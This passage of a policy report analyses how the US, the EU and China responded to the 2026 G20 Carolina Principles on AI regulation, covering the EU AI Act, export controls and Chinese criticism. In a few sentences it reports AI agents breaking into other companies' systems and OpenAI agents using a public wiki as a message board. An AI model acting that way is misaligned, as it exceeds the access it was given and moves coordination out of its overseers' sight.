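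Huang has a point about early rules, because a government that regulates imagined harms may guess wrong, burden harmless products and miss the harms that do occur. But his rule depends on what "actual" means. On a strict reading, a government may not act until somebody gets hurt. A looser reading lets governments require precautions against any kind of harm that has already happened somewhere. This would permit rules on AI agents that break into other companies' systems, because an OpenAI agent had already done this to Hugging Face. Both readings would forbid rules against a danger that has never materialised, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Huang's rule also fits badly with III.6. The benefits that people lose through delay are hypothetical too, and a government that counts them has no obvious reason to leave out hypothetical harms.

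When Kratsios asked what foreign governments should and should not do, Elon Musk said he wanted an environment "relatively free of regulation", in which new things are "default legal", Axios reported. He said that things in the EU are "generally default illegal" and that this slows new technologies down. Virkkunen and representatives of Germany, France and Italy were at the meeting and heard the industry leaders criticise Europe's approach.

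Under Musk's rule, a company could sell any new product without a licence until a government found a reason to restrict it, though courts could still award damages. Taken literally, the rule would abolish the approval that the United States requires for new medicines and passenger aircraft. Such approvals are the kind of sector rules that ministers said they would apply to new technology. Musk probably did not mean to go that far, since he said "relatively" free. His description of Europe was also imprecise, because under the EU AI Act most AI products can go on sale without anyone's permission.

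Musk's rule is about whether a product is legal on the day it appears, and Huang's is a separate rule about what can justify a restriction. The table applies both rules, and the approach that ministers endorsed, to three invented cases. Neither man discussed these cases, so their columns are inferences from what they said.

| Case | Huang's rule | Musk's rule | Carolina Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
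| A chatbot has injured users with bad medical advice | Regulate, because the harm is actual | Legal at launch, but the government may now restrict it | Apply health and consumer law, then fill any gap |
| A company wants to sell a new AI tool that reads X-rays | Require approval only if earlier misdiagnoses count as actual harm | No approval needed before sale | The medical regulator's usual approval applies, perhaps after a supervised trial |
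| Testers suspect that a new model could help to attack a power grid, but nobody has used it that way | No new rule yet | Release is legal | A new rule is possible if existing law leaves a gap |

In their Ministerial Statement, the G20 ministers wrote of "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" and endorsed neither man's rule. A risk-based rule normally applies before anyone is harmed.

Two other speakers asked for things that the Principles do not include. Mark Zuckerberg said that countries should not restrict open-weight models, whose core elements are publicly available. Rozen and Whittington pointed out that such restrictions could hold back his own company's plans. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, opposed a new regulatory body, saying that "a thicket of laws" already covers the technology.

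### Whether the approach serves American companies

Rozen and Whittington reported that American aims at the meeting mostly matched those of the largest AI companies, almost all of which are based in the United States. These companies want less regulation, or a role in writing it. Government requirements could cut their profits by slowing the release of new models or forcing changes to products. The reporters did not claim that the companies had dictated the policy.

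American officials have been fairly open about the commercial aim. Lutnick said it was "an incredibly important part of my portfolio" to make the American technology stack succeed around the world, according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026). A technology stack is the full set of products that AI runs on, from chips and data centres to models and applications. A year earlier, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), a speech headed "Accelerating American AI Exports", described a national plan to keep the United States the leader in AI and make it "the global partner of choice".

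American supporters read the outcome the same way. The Council for Innovation Promotion thanked Lutnick and Kratsios for putting "American technological competitiveness at the center of the international economic agenda" and warned about China's plans to support its small technology companies. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the progress of Chinese open-weight models had made the administration more anxious to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem".

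The administration answers that everyone gains. Kratsios said the American message to guests was "more growth and innovation around the world", and in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial* (2026) he promised opportunity "for Americans and people around the world". IANS (2026) reports that he said at the closing press conference that the Principles would help all G20 countries raise productivity and "national competitiveness". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's main business lobby, also spoke of global growth when it praised the outcome.

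Light regulation can benefit both the country that adopts it and American companies. A hospital in Brazil that buys an American diagnostic tool may treat more patients, and the seller makes a profit. The seller's profit does not make light regulation bad advice. Light rules also leave the market open to Chinese models and local start-ups, so they do not guarantee an American advantage.

But when every country keeps its rules light, the companies already ahead have the most to sell. Lutnick expects those companies to be American. He compared the United States to a teacher and China's open-weight developers to students, who "can't be in the lead" because they learn from American models. In his answer, Kratsios addressed the size of the gains, but not how countries would divide them or the worry that a country that buys its AI abroad comes to depend on the seller.

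The same dispute exists inside the United States, where foreign rivalry does not explain it. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a Republican like Trump, said that stripping states of the power to regulate AI would be a "subsidy" to Big Tech, Fox News reported. The companies are also divided, since Demis Hassabis asked the same ministers for safety tests that could delay his own company's products.

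### The Commerce Department and the White House technology office

Axios reported at the time that the meeting's two American hosts were competing for influence over AI policy. The Commerce Department has most of the legal powers. It includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with companies on testing models. Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president and coordinates policy. A source familiar with the administration's thinking called it a shop of "thinkers" without Commerce's authority.

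The quarrels that Axios described were mostly about running the event:

- Kratsios led the first day, when Musk, Zuckerberg and Hassabis spoke by video. Lutnick led the second and told Axios that he had wanted people "only in person". One source blamed poor coordination for Musk's absence. Another said that Musk's team had always preferred video.
- Officials had planned to avoid the subject of data centres, which had become an issue in the midterm elections, partly because Chinese representatives were in the audience. Kratsios raised it with Musk anyway. He later told reporters that data centres were a "community decision", in line with Trump's position.

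A White House spokesperson called the report "fake news", and Kratsios said, "We're one team." Most of the report comes from unnamed people, some of whom contradict each other, so its details may be unreliable.

In public, Kratsios and Lutnick differed only in emphasis. Kratsios talked about principles for any technology, and Lutnick about standards, investment and supply chains. Axios did not report that Kratsios's office and Commerce wanted different things from the G20, or link either to a side in the larger debates still open in Washington, such as what should replace the Biden administration's rule on exports of advanced chips and models. The rivalry therefore had no visible effect on the American position. It also had little time to affect the Principles, since Kratsios said on the first afternoon that China had already signed.

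The unsettled question of whether to create a new AI body weakened the American case. Axios reported that the administration was still debating one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Yet a White House official had told Reuters that the United States would press others not to set up "new regulatory organizations". That phrase seems broad enough to include a body like FINRA, though officials could say that an industry body is different from a government regulator. Lutnick, asked that week whether the administration would take a heavier hand with AI, replied, "No, the opposite."

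## The European Union: regulation and innovation as compatible

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, holds that a government can both regulate AI and encourage its use. After the Chapel Hill meeting, Virkkunen told Bloomberg that AI was creating new opportunities and new threats, and that the EU was eager to boost innovation, The Star reported. The Commission reasons that people and companies adopt a technology more readily when they trust it, and that clear duties for its makers build this trust. Kratsios had also told G7 ministers that AI needs public trust, but he and the Commission disagree about whether courts and existing sector rules provide enough of it.

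### The case for one law in advance

The European Commission points out in *AI Act*, its online guide to the law, that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. For example, a job applicant whom the system rejects may be unable to tell whether the rejection was unfair. The Commission argues that existing law gives some protection but is "insufficient".

The need for evidence is a better argument for rules in advance than the slowness of courts. A court can compensate the applicant years later only if somebody can show what went wrong, and the evidence may not exist unless the system's maker was required to keep records from the start. If so, existing law does not "adequately" protect the applicant, and new rules pass the test in point III.2 of the Carolina Principles.

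Buyers have a similar problem. A small hospital cannot test a diagnostic tool as thoroughly as the company that built it. If the law makes the company test and document the tool, the hospital can do less checking before buying it, and a careful company is less likely to lose the sale to a careless one.

The European Commission also argues that one law is easier to follow than many. It wrote in *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) that the Act creates "a single market and harmonised rules for trustworthy AI". Without the Act, a start-up in Lisbon selling across the EU could face up to 27 different AI laws. Trump made nearly the same argument about American states when he complained of "50 Approvals". He also wants one set of rules for a large market, but much lighter rules than the EU's.

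The argument is weakest in its claim that regulation increases adoption. OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), and most of the growth to that level came before the Commission could enforce the Act against the company. A defender can plausibly answer that a bank or hospital making decisions about other people needs more assurance than someone trying a free chatbot, who risks little. But the duties that cover such decisions have not taken effect, so nobody can yet measure whether they increase adoption.

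### What the AI Act required by September 2026

Shortly before the Chapel Hill meeting, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. The Council, in which the member states' governments vote, gave its final approval in June 2026, and the changes entered into force on 27 July, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). The table combines the Commission's dates with those in the Council's announcement, which the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

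| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI; labels on deepfakes | None |
| December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content | New ban; shorter grace period |
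| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national authorities to set up regulatory sandboxes | Postponed |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that sort CVs or score borrowers | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products | Postponed |

When ministers met, the EU was already enforcing its rules on general-purpose models but had postponed most of its rules on particular uses of AI. Makers of general-purpose models must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act gives makers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 two more years to comply.

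Companies with the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce its "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. According to the Commission, most of the companies concerned had signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply.

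The postponement also made the Principles easier for the EU to endorse. The duties on credit scoring, which are hard to reconcile with III.2, were still 15 months away in September 2026.

The Omnibus also reduced some of the duplication. It exempted machinery from the Act's direct application and let the Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead, which is close to what III.1 recommends. For medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the product law already contains similar ones. Under the recitals published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it can do this only where the product law gives "an equivalent level of protection". The mechanism covers only product laws, so the overlap remains for a bank that scores borrowers.

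### The requests to AI companies

The Commission first used its new powers to send questions to more than 30 AI companies. The requests went out on 24 August, as Mätzler, a lawyer for makers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI") models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan mistakenly dated them to 1 September, the day the Chapel Hill meeting opened. Virkkunen discussed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on 26 August. The same day, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

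The later date probably comes from a Commission statement on 1 September, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. Many readers therefore learned of the requests while Virkkunen was in North Carolina, but events there cannot have prompted the requests.

The legal basis is Article 91 of the Act, which lets the Commission demand documents and information from makers of general-purpose models. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline, according to the Commission's summary of *Article 91*. The Commission did not identify the recipients, and the press reports do not give the deadline.

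The questions fell into two groups:

- **Safety and security.** Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release.
- **Copyright and transparency.** The Commission asked how companies comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

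According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Fewer probably received the security questions, since Mätzler writes that makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

The companies whose models had caused the most alarm may not have received a letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in July that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, The Star reported. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent requests to some developers of the "most advanced" models but had left out others because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission has not disclosed which group OpenAI and Anthropic belong to.

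A request is an early step that can come before a formal investigation. A company that does not reply can receive a second request and then a fine. A false or misleading reply can also lead to a fine. For breaches of the Act itself, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's tone hardened after the Chapel Hill meeting. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and by 7 September the company had filed an incident report with the Commission. Four days later Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

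Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely. The Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue first, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Regnier's statement was therefore a warning rather than an order. Staffing may also limit what the Commission can do. Stan reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people.

### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

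The EU also regulates AI companies through laws that it did not write for AI. On 31 August, the day before the ministers met, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer users' questions by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

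OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce the risks the service poses to areas such as elections, public security and children's well-being. It must also undergo an independent audit every year, give vetted researchers access to data and keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. PPC Land notes that the designation is not a finding that the company broke the law.

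American officials oppose much of the Digital Services Act, yet the designation fits the Carolina Principles rather well. Under III.3, governments rely on existing law and help regulators find a route where it does "not fit neatly". The Commission applied an existing law for search engines to a new product that resembled one, without asking for new legislation. A preference for existing rules does not always mean lighter regulation, because those rules may already be strict, as the EU's are for large platforms.

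### Germany, France and Italy

Germany, France and Italy are G20 members in their own right. Axios does not quote their representatives in Chapel Hill, so the best evidence of their views is how they have acted on the AI Act.

They once argued for something close to the American position. In November 2023, while EU institutions were negotiating the Act, the three governments circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, an earlier name for general-purpose models. They wrote that the risks lay in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for developers, initially without penalties. Negotiators put binding duties into the Act anyway, and all 27 member states endorsed the result in February 2024.

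Since then Germany and France have mostly pushed for relief for their industries. At a digital summit in Berlin in November 2025, both called for a delay to the high-risk rules. Nearly 50 chief executives of European companies had already asked the Commission in July 2025 to "stop the clock" for two years, complaining of "unclear, overlapping" regulations, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

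Italy is harder to describe as favoring lighter regulation. In September 2025 it became the first EU country to pass a broad AI law of its own, which includes prison terms for harmful deepfakes. Because this law applies in addition to the EU's AI Act, it weakens the Commission's argument that the Act spares companies from having to follow different national laws.

National governments may also want to keep the Commission from taking over supervision, which is a different aim from reducing companies' duties. The member states submitted 226 pages of comments and amendments on a draft of the Omnibus, and Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* described their growing desire to regain control over its most sensitive parts. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that a later draft limited the powers of the Commission's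 AI Office. In the final law, national authorities kept responsibility for AI in areas such as policing, border control and finance.

Germany and France therefore probably found the Principles easier to endorse than the Commission did, at least on AI in industry. But none of the three can relax the Act alone, because it is EU law and changing it requires a Commission proposal, enough votes in the Council and the European Parliament's agreement.

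### Why the EU endorsed the text

Virkkunen did not tell Axios or Bloomberg why the EU had endorsed the Principles. One explanation is that the EU made no legal concessions by doing so, because the text is non-binding and does not change any member's legal system.

The Commission's conduct supports this explanation. It designated ChatGPT two days before the endorsement and threatened recalls nine days after, which would be odd for an institution that thought it had promised lighter regulation. However, the limited legal consequences of endorsing explain only why the EU had little reason to refuse. Endorsing also had some political drawback, since companies that want a weaker AI Act can now quote a text that the EU endorsed.

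Another explanation is that the EU was already simplifying its rules, and the dates support this. According to the EEAS page, the effort began with a call by EU leaders in October 2024, before Trump won the presidential election. In November 2024 the leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus a year later, and it took effect about five weeks before the Chapel Hill meeting. When ministers endorsed III.5, on updating rules that no longer suit the technology, Virkkunen could regard it as describing what the EU had just done.

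This gives the EU a positive reason to agree, because the text supports Virkkunen's programme at home. But the Omnibus kept the duties on makers of general-purpose models and added a new ban, so the EU's reason to agree does not mean that Brussels had adopted the American view of AI.

The EU also faced the American trade pressure that Bloomberg described, which targeted digital rules that the largest American technology companies oppose. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The word "unjustified" lets the EU maintain that its own rules are justified. Lutnick went to Brussels in November 2025 and linked relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules.

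The EU kept enforcing the rules that Washington wanted changed, which suggests that this pressure was not decisive. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million in December 2025, opened an investigation into X and its chatbot Grok the next month, and issued preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, according to PPC Land. It also fined two Chinese-owned shopping sites, Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), which is evidence against the complaint that the law targets American companies.

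Trade pressure could still have affected the smaller decision to endorse the principles. Refusing a non-binding text would have annoyed the Americans during a tariff dispute and brought the EU no legal benefit. Pressure may also have influenced the simplification; the Commission proposed the Omnibus in the same month that Lutnick visited Brussels. But no official or document connects the tariffs to the endorsement, and the other two explanations are enough to account for it.

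The EU did not get an agreement on risk. Neither of the texts that Virkkunen endorsed contains a plan for the joint preparation she called for after the meeting. This may be because it is difficult to get so many countries to agree, as she mentioned in the same interview, although she did not say whether the EU had asked for more. She told Axios that the EU was discussing one part of the work, testing models before release, with its partners in the G7, which has far fewer members and does not include China or Russia.

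## China: endorsement alongside criticism of US motives

China endorsed the Carolina Principles, but its ministries did not use that name in their domestic reports on the Chapel Hill meeting. The reports were polite and focused on China's proposals. The harsh criticism of American AI policy came from two sources that do not formally speak for the government: a social media account linked to state television and a university researcher.

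### What the ministries reported

Securities Times published the science ministry's account in *科技部部长阴和俊率团赴美国出席2026年二十国集团创新部长级会议*. Science minister Yin Hejun said that countries had to face the opportunities and challenges of new technologies together, and he offered Chinese help in building AI capacity around the world. The ministry reported agreement on workers' AI skills and on policy principles for innovation in AI and emerging technologies, which are almost certainly the Carolina Principles.

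The article went online at 15:07 Beijing time on 2 September, which was 3:07 a.m. in Chapel Hill, before the second day began. This timing supports Kratsios's statement to reporters the previous afternoon that China had already signed. The article also says that Yin met the science ministers of Britain and Argentina or their representatives.

On the trade side, vice-minister Jiang Chenghua met the heads of the American and Brazilian delegations, among others, according to a commerce ministry account carried by Yicai. He cited a July speech in which President Xi Jinping called on countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Jiang also praised open-source AI as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and asked for an "open, fair and non-discriminatory" global system of standards. Lutnick later said of the American meeting with Chinese officials,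 "We really talked about how we could work together," according to The Star.

Neither ministry mentioned the advice to rely on existing rules or that the United States had proposed the text. A Chinese reader would have learned that the G20 had agreed on innovation and training, and that China had argued for openness.

### Why China could sign while regulating AI closely

By the start of 2026 China had built up its strict rules for AI services one technology at a time.

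| Rules | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies register influential algorithms and let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Provisions on "deep synthesis" | January 2023 | Companies label deepfakes and check users' identities |
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Services that could sway public opinion undergo a security assessment and registration |
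| Measures on labelling AI-generated content | September 2025 | Content carries visible labels and hidden markers |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | The state supports AI research and strengthens ethics rules and risk monitoring |

The Interim Measures matter most for chatbots. They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages national unity, and they require services to uphold "core socialist values". In practice, a company needs the authorities' approval before offering a chatbot to the public. But the measures exempt research and any product not offered to the public in China, so they deal mainly with what users see, whereas the EU's duties for general-purpose models concern the model itself.

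Some of China's AI regulation fits the Carolina Principles quite well. China's internet regulator issued the Interim Measures jointly with six other authorities, and under the measures, ministries are to supervise generative AI in their own fields, much as point III.1 advises. The measures also build on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, which is close to III.3. At the start of 2026 China still had no general AI law like the EU's, so on paper its system is easier to reconcile with the Principles than the EU AI Act is.

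China fits the principles less well in one respect, because it has written new rules for recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then chatbots. This is close to treating each technology as the "first-of-its-kind" problem that Kratsios warned against. Chinese officials could answer that older laws left gaps, and III.2 allows new rules in that case. China's requirement of approval before launch also resembles the "default illegal" system that Musk criticised, but ministers did not adopt his view. The preamble's sentence on national sovereignty protects Chinese rules from American objections as much as it protects European rules.

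China's international proposals did not prevent its endorsement either. China launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China Electronics News' *数智赋能驱动创新发展* (2026) reports that Xi made four further proposals at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. He called for open cooperation, exchange between civilisations and better global governance, and urged countries to be more aware of risk and keep AI "safe and controllable".

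The preamble allows for such proposals. But China wants both international coordination and freedom to make its own rules, and these aims can conflict. It would probably say that states can set common rules as equals at the UN, whereas the United States and its companies would write rules that favour themselves. Chinese criticism published around the time of the meeting repeatedly expresses that suspicion.

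### The criticism of Anthropic before the meeting

On 30 August, two days before the ministers met, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account in the network of the state broadcaster CCTV, published a long attack on Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), Chinese authorities often use the account to signal official thinking. The post is therefore better evidence of the government's views than an ordinary newspaper column, although no ministry signed it.

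Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026) starts with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It says that China's industry ministry had warned more than a month earlier of a "backdoor" that sent users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. It also objects that, since 14 August, the tool has let AI decide by default which actions it may take. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

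Some of the evidence in the post is thin. It relies on developers' complaints on the software site GitHub, and one of the settings it criticises, which has "dangerously" in its name, skips permission checks only after the user turns it on.

The post's larger complaint is about who decides which models are dangerous. It argues that if an American company has that power, its competitors will always be labeled "unsafe". It accuses the United States of calling cheaper and more open Chinese models a security threat in order to block them.

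The post sets two conditions for serious talks on AI between the two countries:

- They must separate real security threats from mere technological competition, and all participants must draw the line together.
- The United States must first show that the rules bind its own companies. The post suggests that it investigate them, disclose how they identify users, and accept audits by third parties.

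Under these conditions, governments could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might cause serious damage. The post also criticizes Washington for weakening its own plan by cutting the government's pre-release access to new models from 90 days to 30 and keeping it voluntary. The oversight it calls for goes further than the Carolina Principles, which omit such tests. China could hold this view and still endorse the principles, but the criticism is odd given China's support for a text that American officials presented as a victory for light regulation.

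### The Global Times argument

The fullest Chinese critique of the Principles themselves appeared on 11 September in Global Times, a newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's press group. The article, by an associate professor at Fudan University's development institute in Shanghai, presents the Principles as rules that the United States is pushing through the G20. It does not mention that China had endorsed them nine days earlier.

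The author starts with US domestic policy, arguing that Washington wants rules that are uniform, predictable and cheap for American companies, not an end to regulation. It has also tried to stop individual states from adding their own rules. In the author's view, the government needs these companies to achieve breakthroughs, while the companies want fewer obstacles over safety, privacy, copyright and building data centres. As evidence, the author cites Lutnick's support for training AI on copyrighted works and Huang's advice against regulating theoretical harm.

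This premise is mostly sound, and Trump says much the same when he complains about state laws. The explanation of the timing is weaker. It links the Principles to the midterm elections in November, on the grounds that the administration wanted to reassure investors while voters were protesting against data centres. But technology was already among the themes of the American G20 presidency when it began in December 2025, and a non-binding foreign-policy text seems unlikely to do much for investors.

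The author's next premise is that AI becomes cheaper per customer as a company gains customers, so American companies need buyers abroad and would like similar, inexpensive rules everywhere. The author cites a 2025 White House order on exporting the "American AI technology stack", which seeks worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. In the author's view, the Principles supply the rules for this plan. The G20 was a useful place to launch them because it includes China, India and Brazil as well as American allies.

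The order is good evidence of the American aim. It is less clear that the Principles will achieve that aim, because they do not call for buying American products, and light rules let Chinese developers in too.

Finally, the author notes an apparent contradiction in the United States asking other countries to lower barriers to AI while restricting China's access to advanced chips and computing power. In the author's account, the two are consistent because the actual US policy is to spread technology to partners and set limits on competitors. The author concludes that the main contest is over whose chips, models, standards and rules become everyone else's default, and that how heavily AI is regulated is secondary.

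### Export controls on chips and models

The United States has limited China's access to AI hardware since October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia designed slightly slower chips for Chinese customers. The reasoning is that developers need huge numbers of such chips to train and run advanced models, so a country with fewer of them should progress more slowly.

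The Trump administration has kept the core of this policy but made some exceptions. In May 2025 it said it would scrap a Biden rule that would have limited exports of chips and some models to most of the world. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The best chips remained off limits. In Chapel Hill, Lutnick indicated that he saw no reason to ease the restrictions.

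In June 2026 the administration also applied export controls to AI models, temporarily barring foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Bloomberg report in The Star took this as a sign that Washington wants to keep models capable of powerful cyberattacks from its adversaries. But the block also affected close allies in Europe.

The June episode fits the Global Times formula badly, because the United States restricted its partners too. Yet it supports another of the article's points, that being able to use AI is different from having one's own AI capability. A bank in Frankfurt or Tokyo can sign a contract for an American model, build its software around it and then lose access because of a decision in Washington. India's case for building national models rests on a similar worry. The Global Times article does not mention the June limits, though they would have been a better example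 of dependence than any it gives.

By September, no lasting US controls stopped American developers from serving Chinese customers. The remaining barrier to Claude in China was Anthropic's own 2025 decision to block Chinese-controlled companies, for which it cited US national security. Bloomberg reports that the block does not seem to have worked well. It also reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials fear others could use Anthropic's Mythos model as a weapon against China, and ask why the company denies them the model for normal purposes.

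American companies answer that Chinese ones have copied their work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of fake accounts to "distil" its models, which means training other models on their answers, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic said that distillation is generally legitimate, but that this use broke its terms of service and undermined export controls. It later accused Alibaba of similar conduct, and Alibaba had not responded when Bloomberg wrote about it in August. An AI governance centre at Fudan University has described the American campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease over Chinese open-source models.

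### The American reply and the Chinese alternative

An American official could reject the charge of contradiction because product rules determine what a company must do before it sells something, while export controls determine which foreigners may buy it. A government can want few formalities for medical software and still block the sale to a rival of chips that could train a model for cyberattacks. The Principles also contain no promise of free trade in technology. China knew about the chip controls when it endorsed the Principles, and it strictly controls which chatbots its own public can use.

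This reply is convincing on consistency, but it does not refute the author's conclusion, because American officials openly want their technology to become the world's default. To answer that conclusion, they need to argue that buyers remain free to choose, since other governments can compare American models with Chinese ones and light rules make it easier to switch between them. The June block makes this argument harder to accept, at least for customers who need the most capable models and cannot easily replace them.

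Global Times instead proposes "fair" governance of innovation, which would combine support for innovation with responsibility for safety, fairer access to AI capability, and each country's freedom to choose its policies. It argues that developing countries need AI that they can choose for themselves, afford and keep using. The official Chinese position is similar. In Chapel Hill, Jiang spoke of open source and of sharing the benefits of AI.

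The idea points to a real gap, because a poor country gains little from light rules if it has no data centres and few engineers. But it leaves open who would pay for the missing capacity and which institution would judge what is fair. The Carolina Principles already include each country's freedom to choose its own policies.

The proposal would also help Chinese companies, many of which release open-weight models. It would serve domestic companies while offering something useful to others, as American policy may also do. A user who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if the developer or its government objects, which reduces one kind of dependence. The user still needs chips and relies on the original developer for better versions.

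### Whether China signed for tactical reasons

TechRepublic wrote that China's endorsement reflected "tactical pragmatism". It argued that China and the US both want few restrictions abroad to protect their market positions, but it cited no Chinese official or document.

The timing makes the claim somewhat plausible. Xi was due in Washington on 24 September, and a public quarrel over a non-binding text would have been a poor start to the visit. China also had its own meetings to run as 2026 chair of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. In July, APEC's digital and AI ministers met in the Chinese city of Chengdu and adopted a statement with the agreement of all parties, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). The United States belongs to APEC, so within six weeks each country had supported an AI text at a meeting the other hosted,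 though no source describes this as a bargain.

China's behaviour at other G20 meetings is evidence against the idea that it simply wanted to please the Americans:

- On 1 September it refused the US-drafted statement of the finance ministers in Asheville, as Bernama's *China Opts Out Of Joining Other G20 Members On Rectifying Global Imbalances* (2026) reports. The text spoke of "nonmarket policies and practices", a phrase that American officials often use about China.
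- A foreign ministry spokesperson then said that China "deeply regrets" the lack of a communiqué, according to a translation of Yuyuan Tantian's *Why China Regrets That This G20 Meeting Failed to Issue a Communiqué* (2026).
- On 3 September the commerce ministry called American talk of "economic imbalances" a cover for protectionism, according to Xinhua's *China opposes using G20 to hype so-called "economic imbalances"* (2026).
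- At the trade ministers' meeting in Milwaukee on 30 September and 1 October, China joined a statement against using food as a weapon. The meeting produced no agreed text on overcapacity, forced labour or reform of equal treatment in trade. Xinhua's *China upholds principles, promotes dialogue at G20 trade ministers' meeting* (2026) reports that the host had accepted changes to the food text that China and other developing countries wanted.

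China was willing to block American texts just before Xi's visit and to resist American proposals just after it. It agreed to texts that left its policies alone or took its concerns into account. The Carolina Principles left its policies alone, since they required no change to Chinese law and contained no complaints about Chinese industry.

TechRepublic's explanation is partly right. Chinese developers would benefit from light rules in foreign markets, as American ones would. But a wish for light rules everywhere doesn't fit China's controls at home or its calls for a global framework. A simpler explanation is that endorsing the principles required little of China and the text contained little that it opposed. A desire for calm before the summit may have helped, though the finance dispute suggests it was not decisive.

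### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September for their second summit of the year. The two governments launched a dialogue on AI but did not resolve their competition over technology, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much Trump and Xi settled. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a weaker agreement to continue talking and to discuss a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. It quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying that there were "no specific new AI developments". The two governments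 may have agreed to open the channel but not yet on how it would work.

Even a modest notification system would go further than the Carolina Principles. It would also address part of what Yuyuan Tantian demanded, since the two governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, but it would not meet the demand for audits of American companies.

The leaders still described the problem differently. Xi said AI must stay "under human control". Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard, Mills reports. Trump's position is close to the one the United States took in Chapel Hill.

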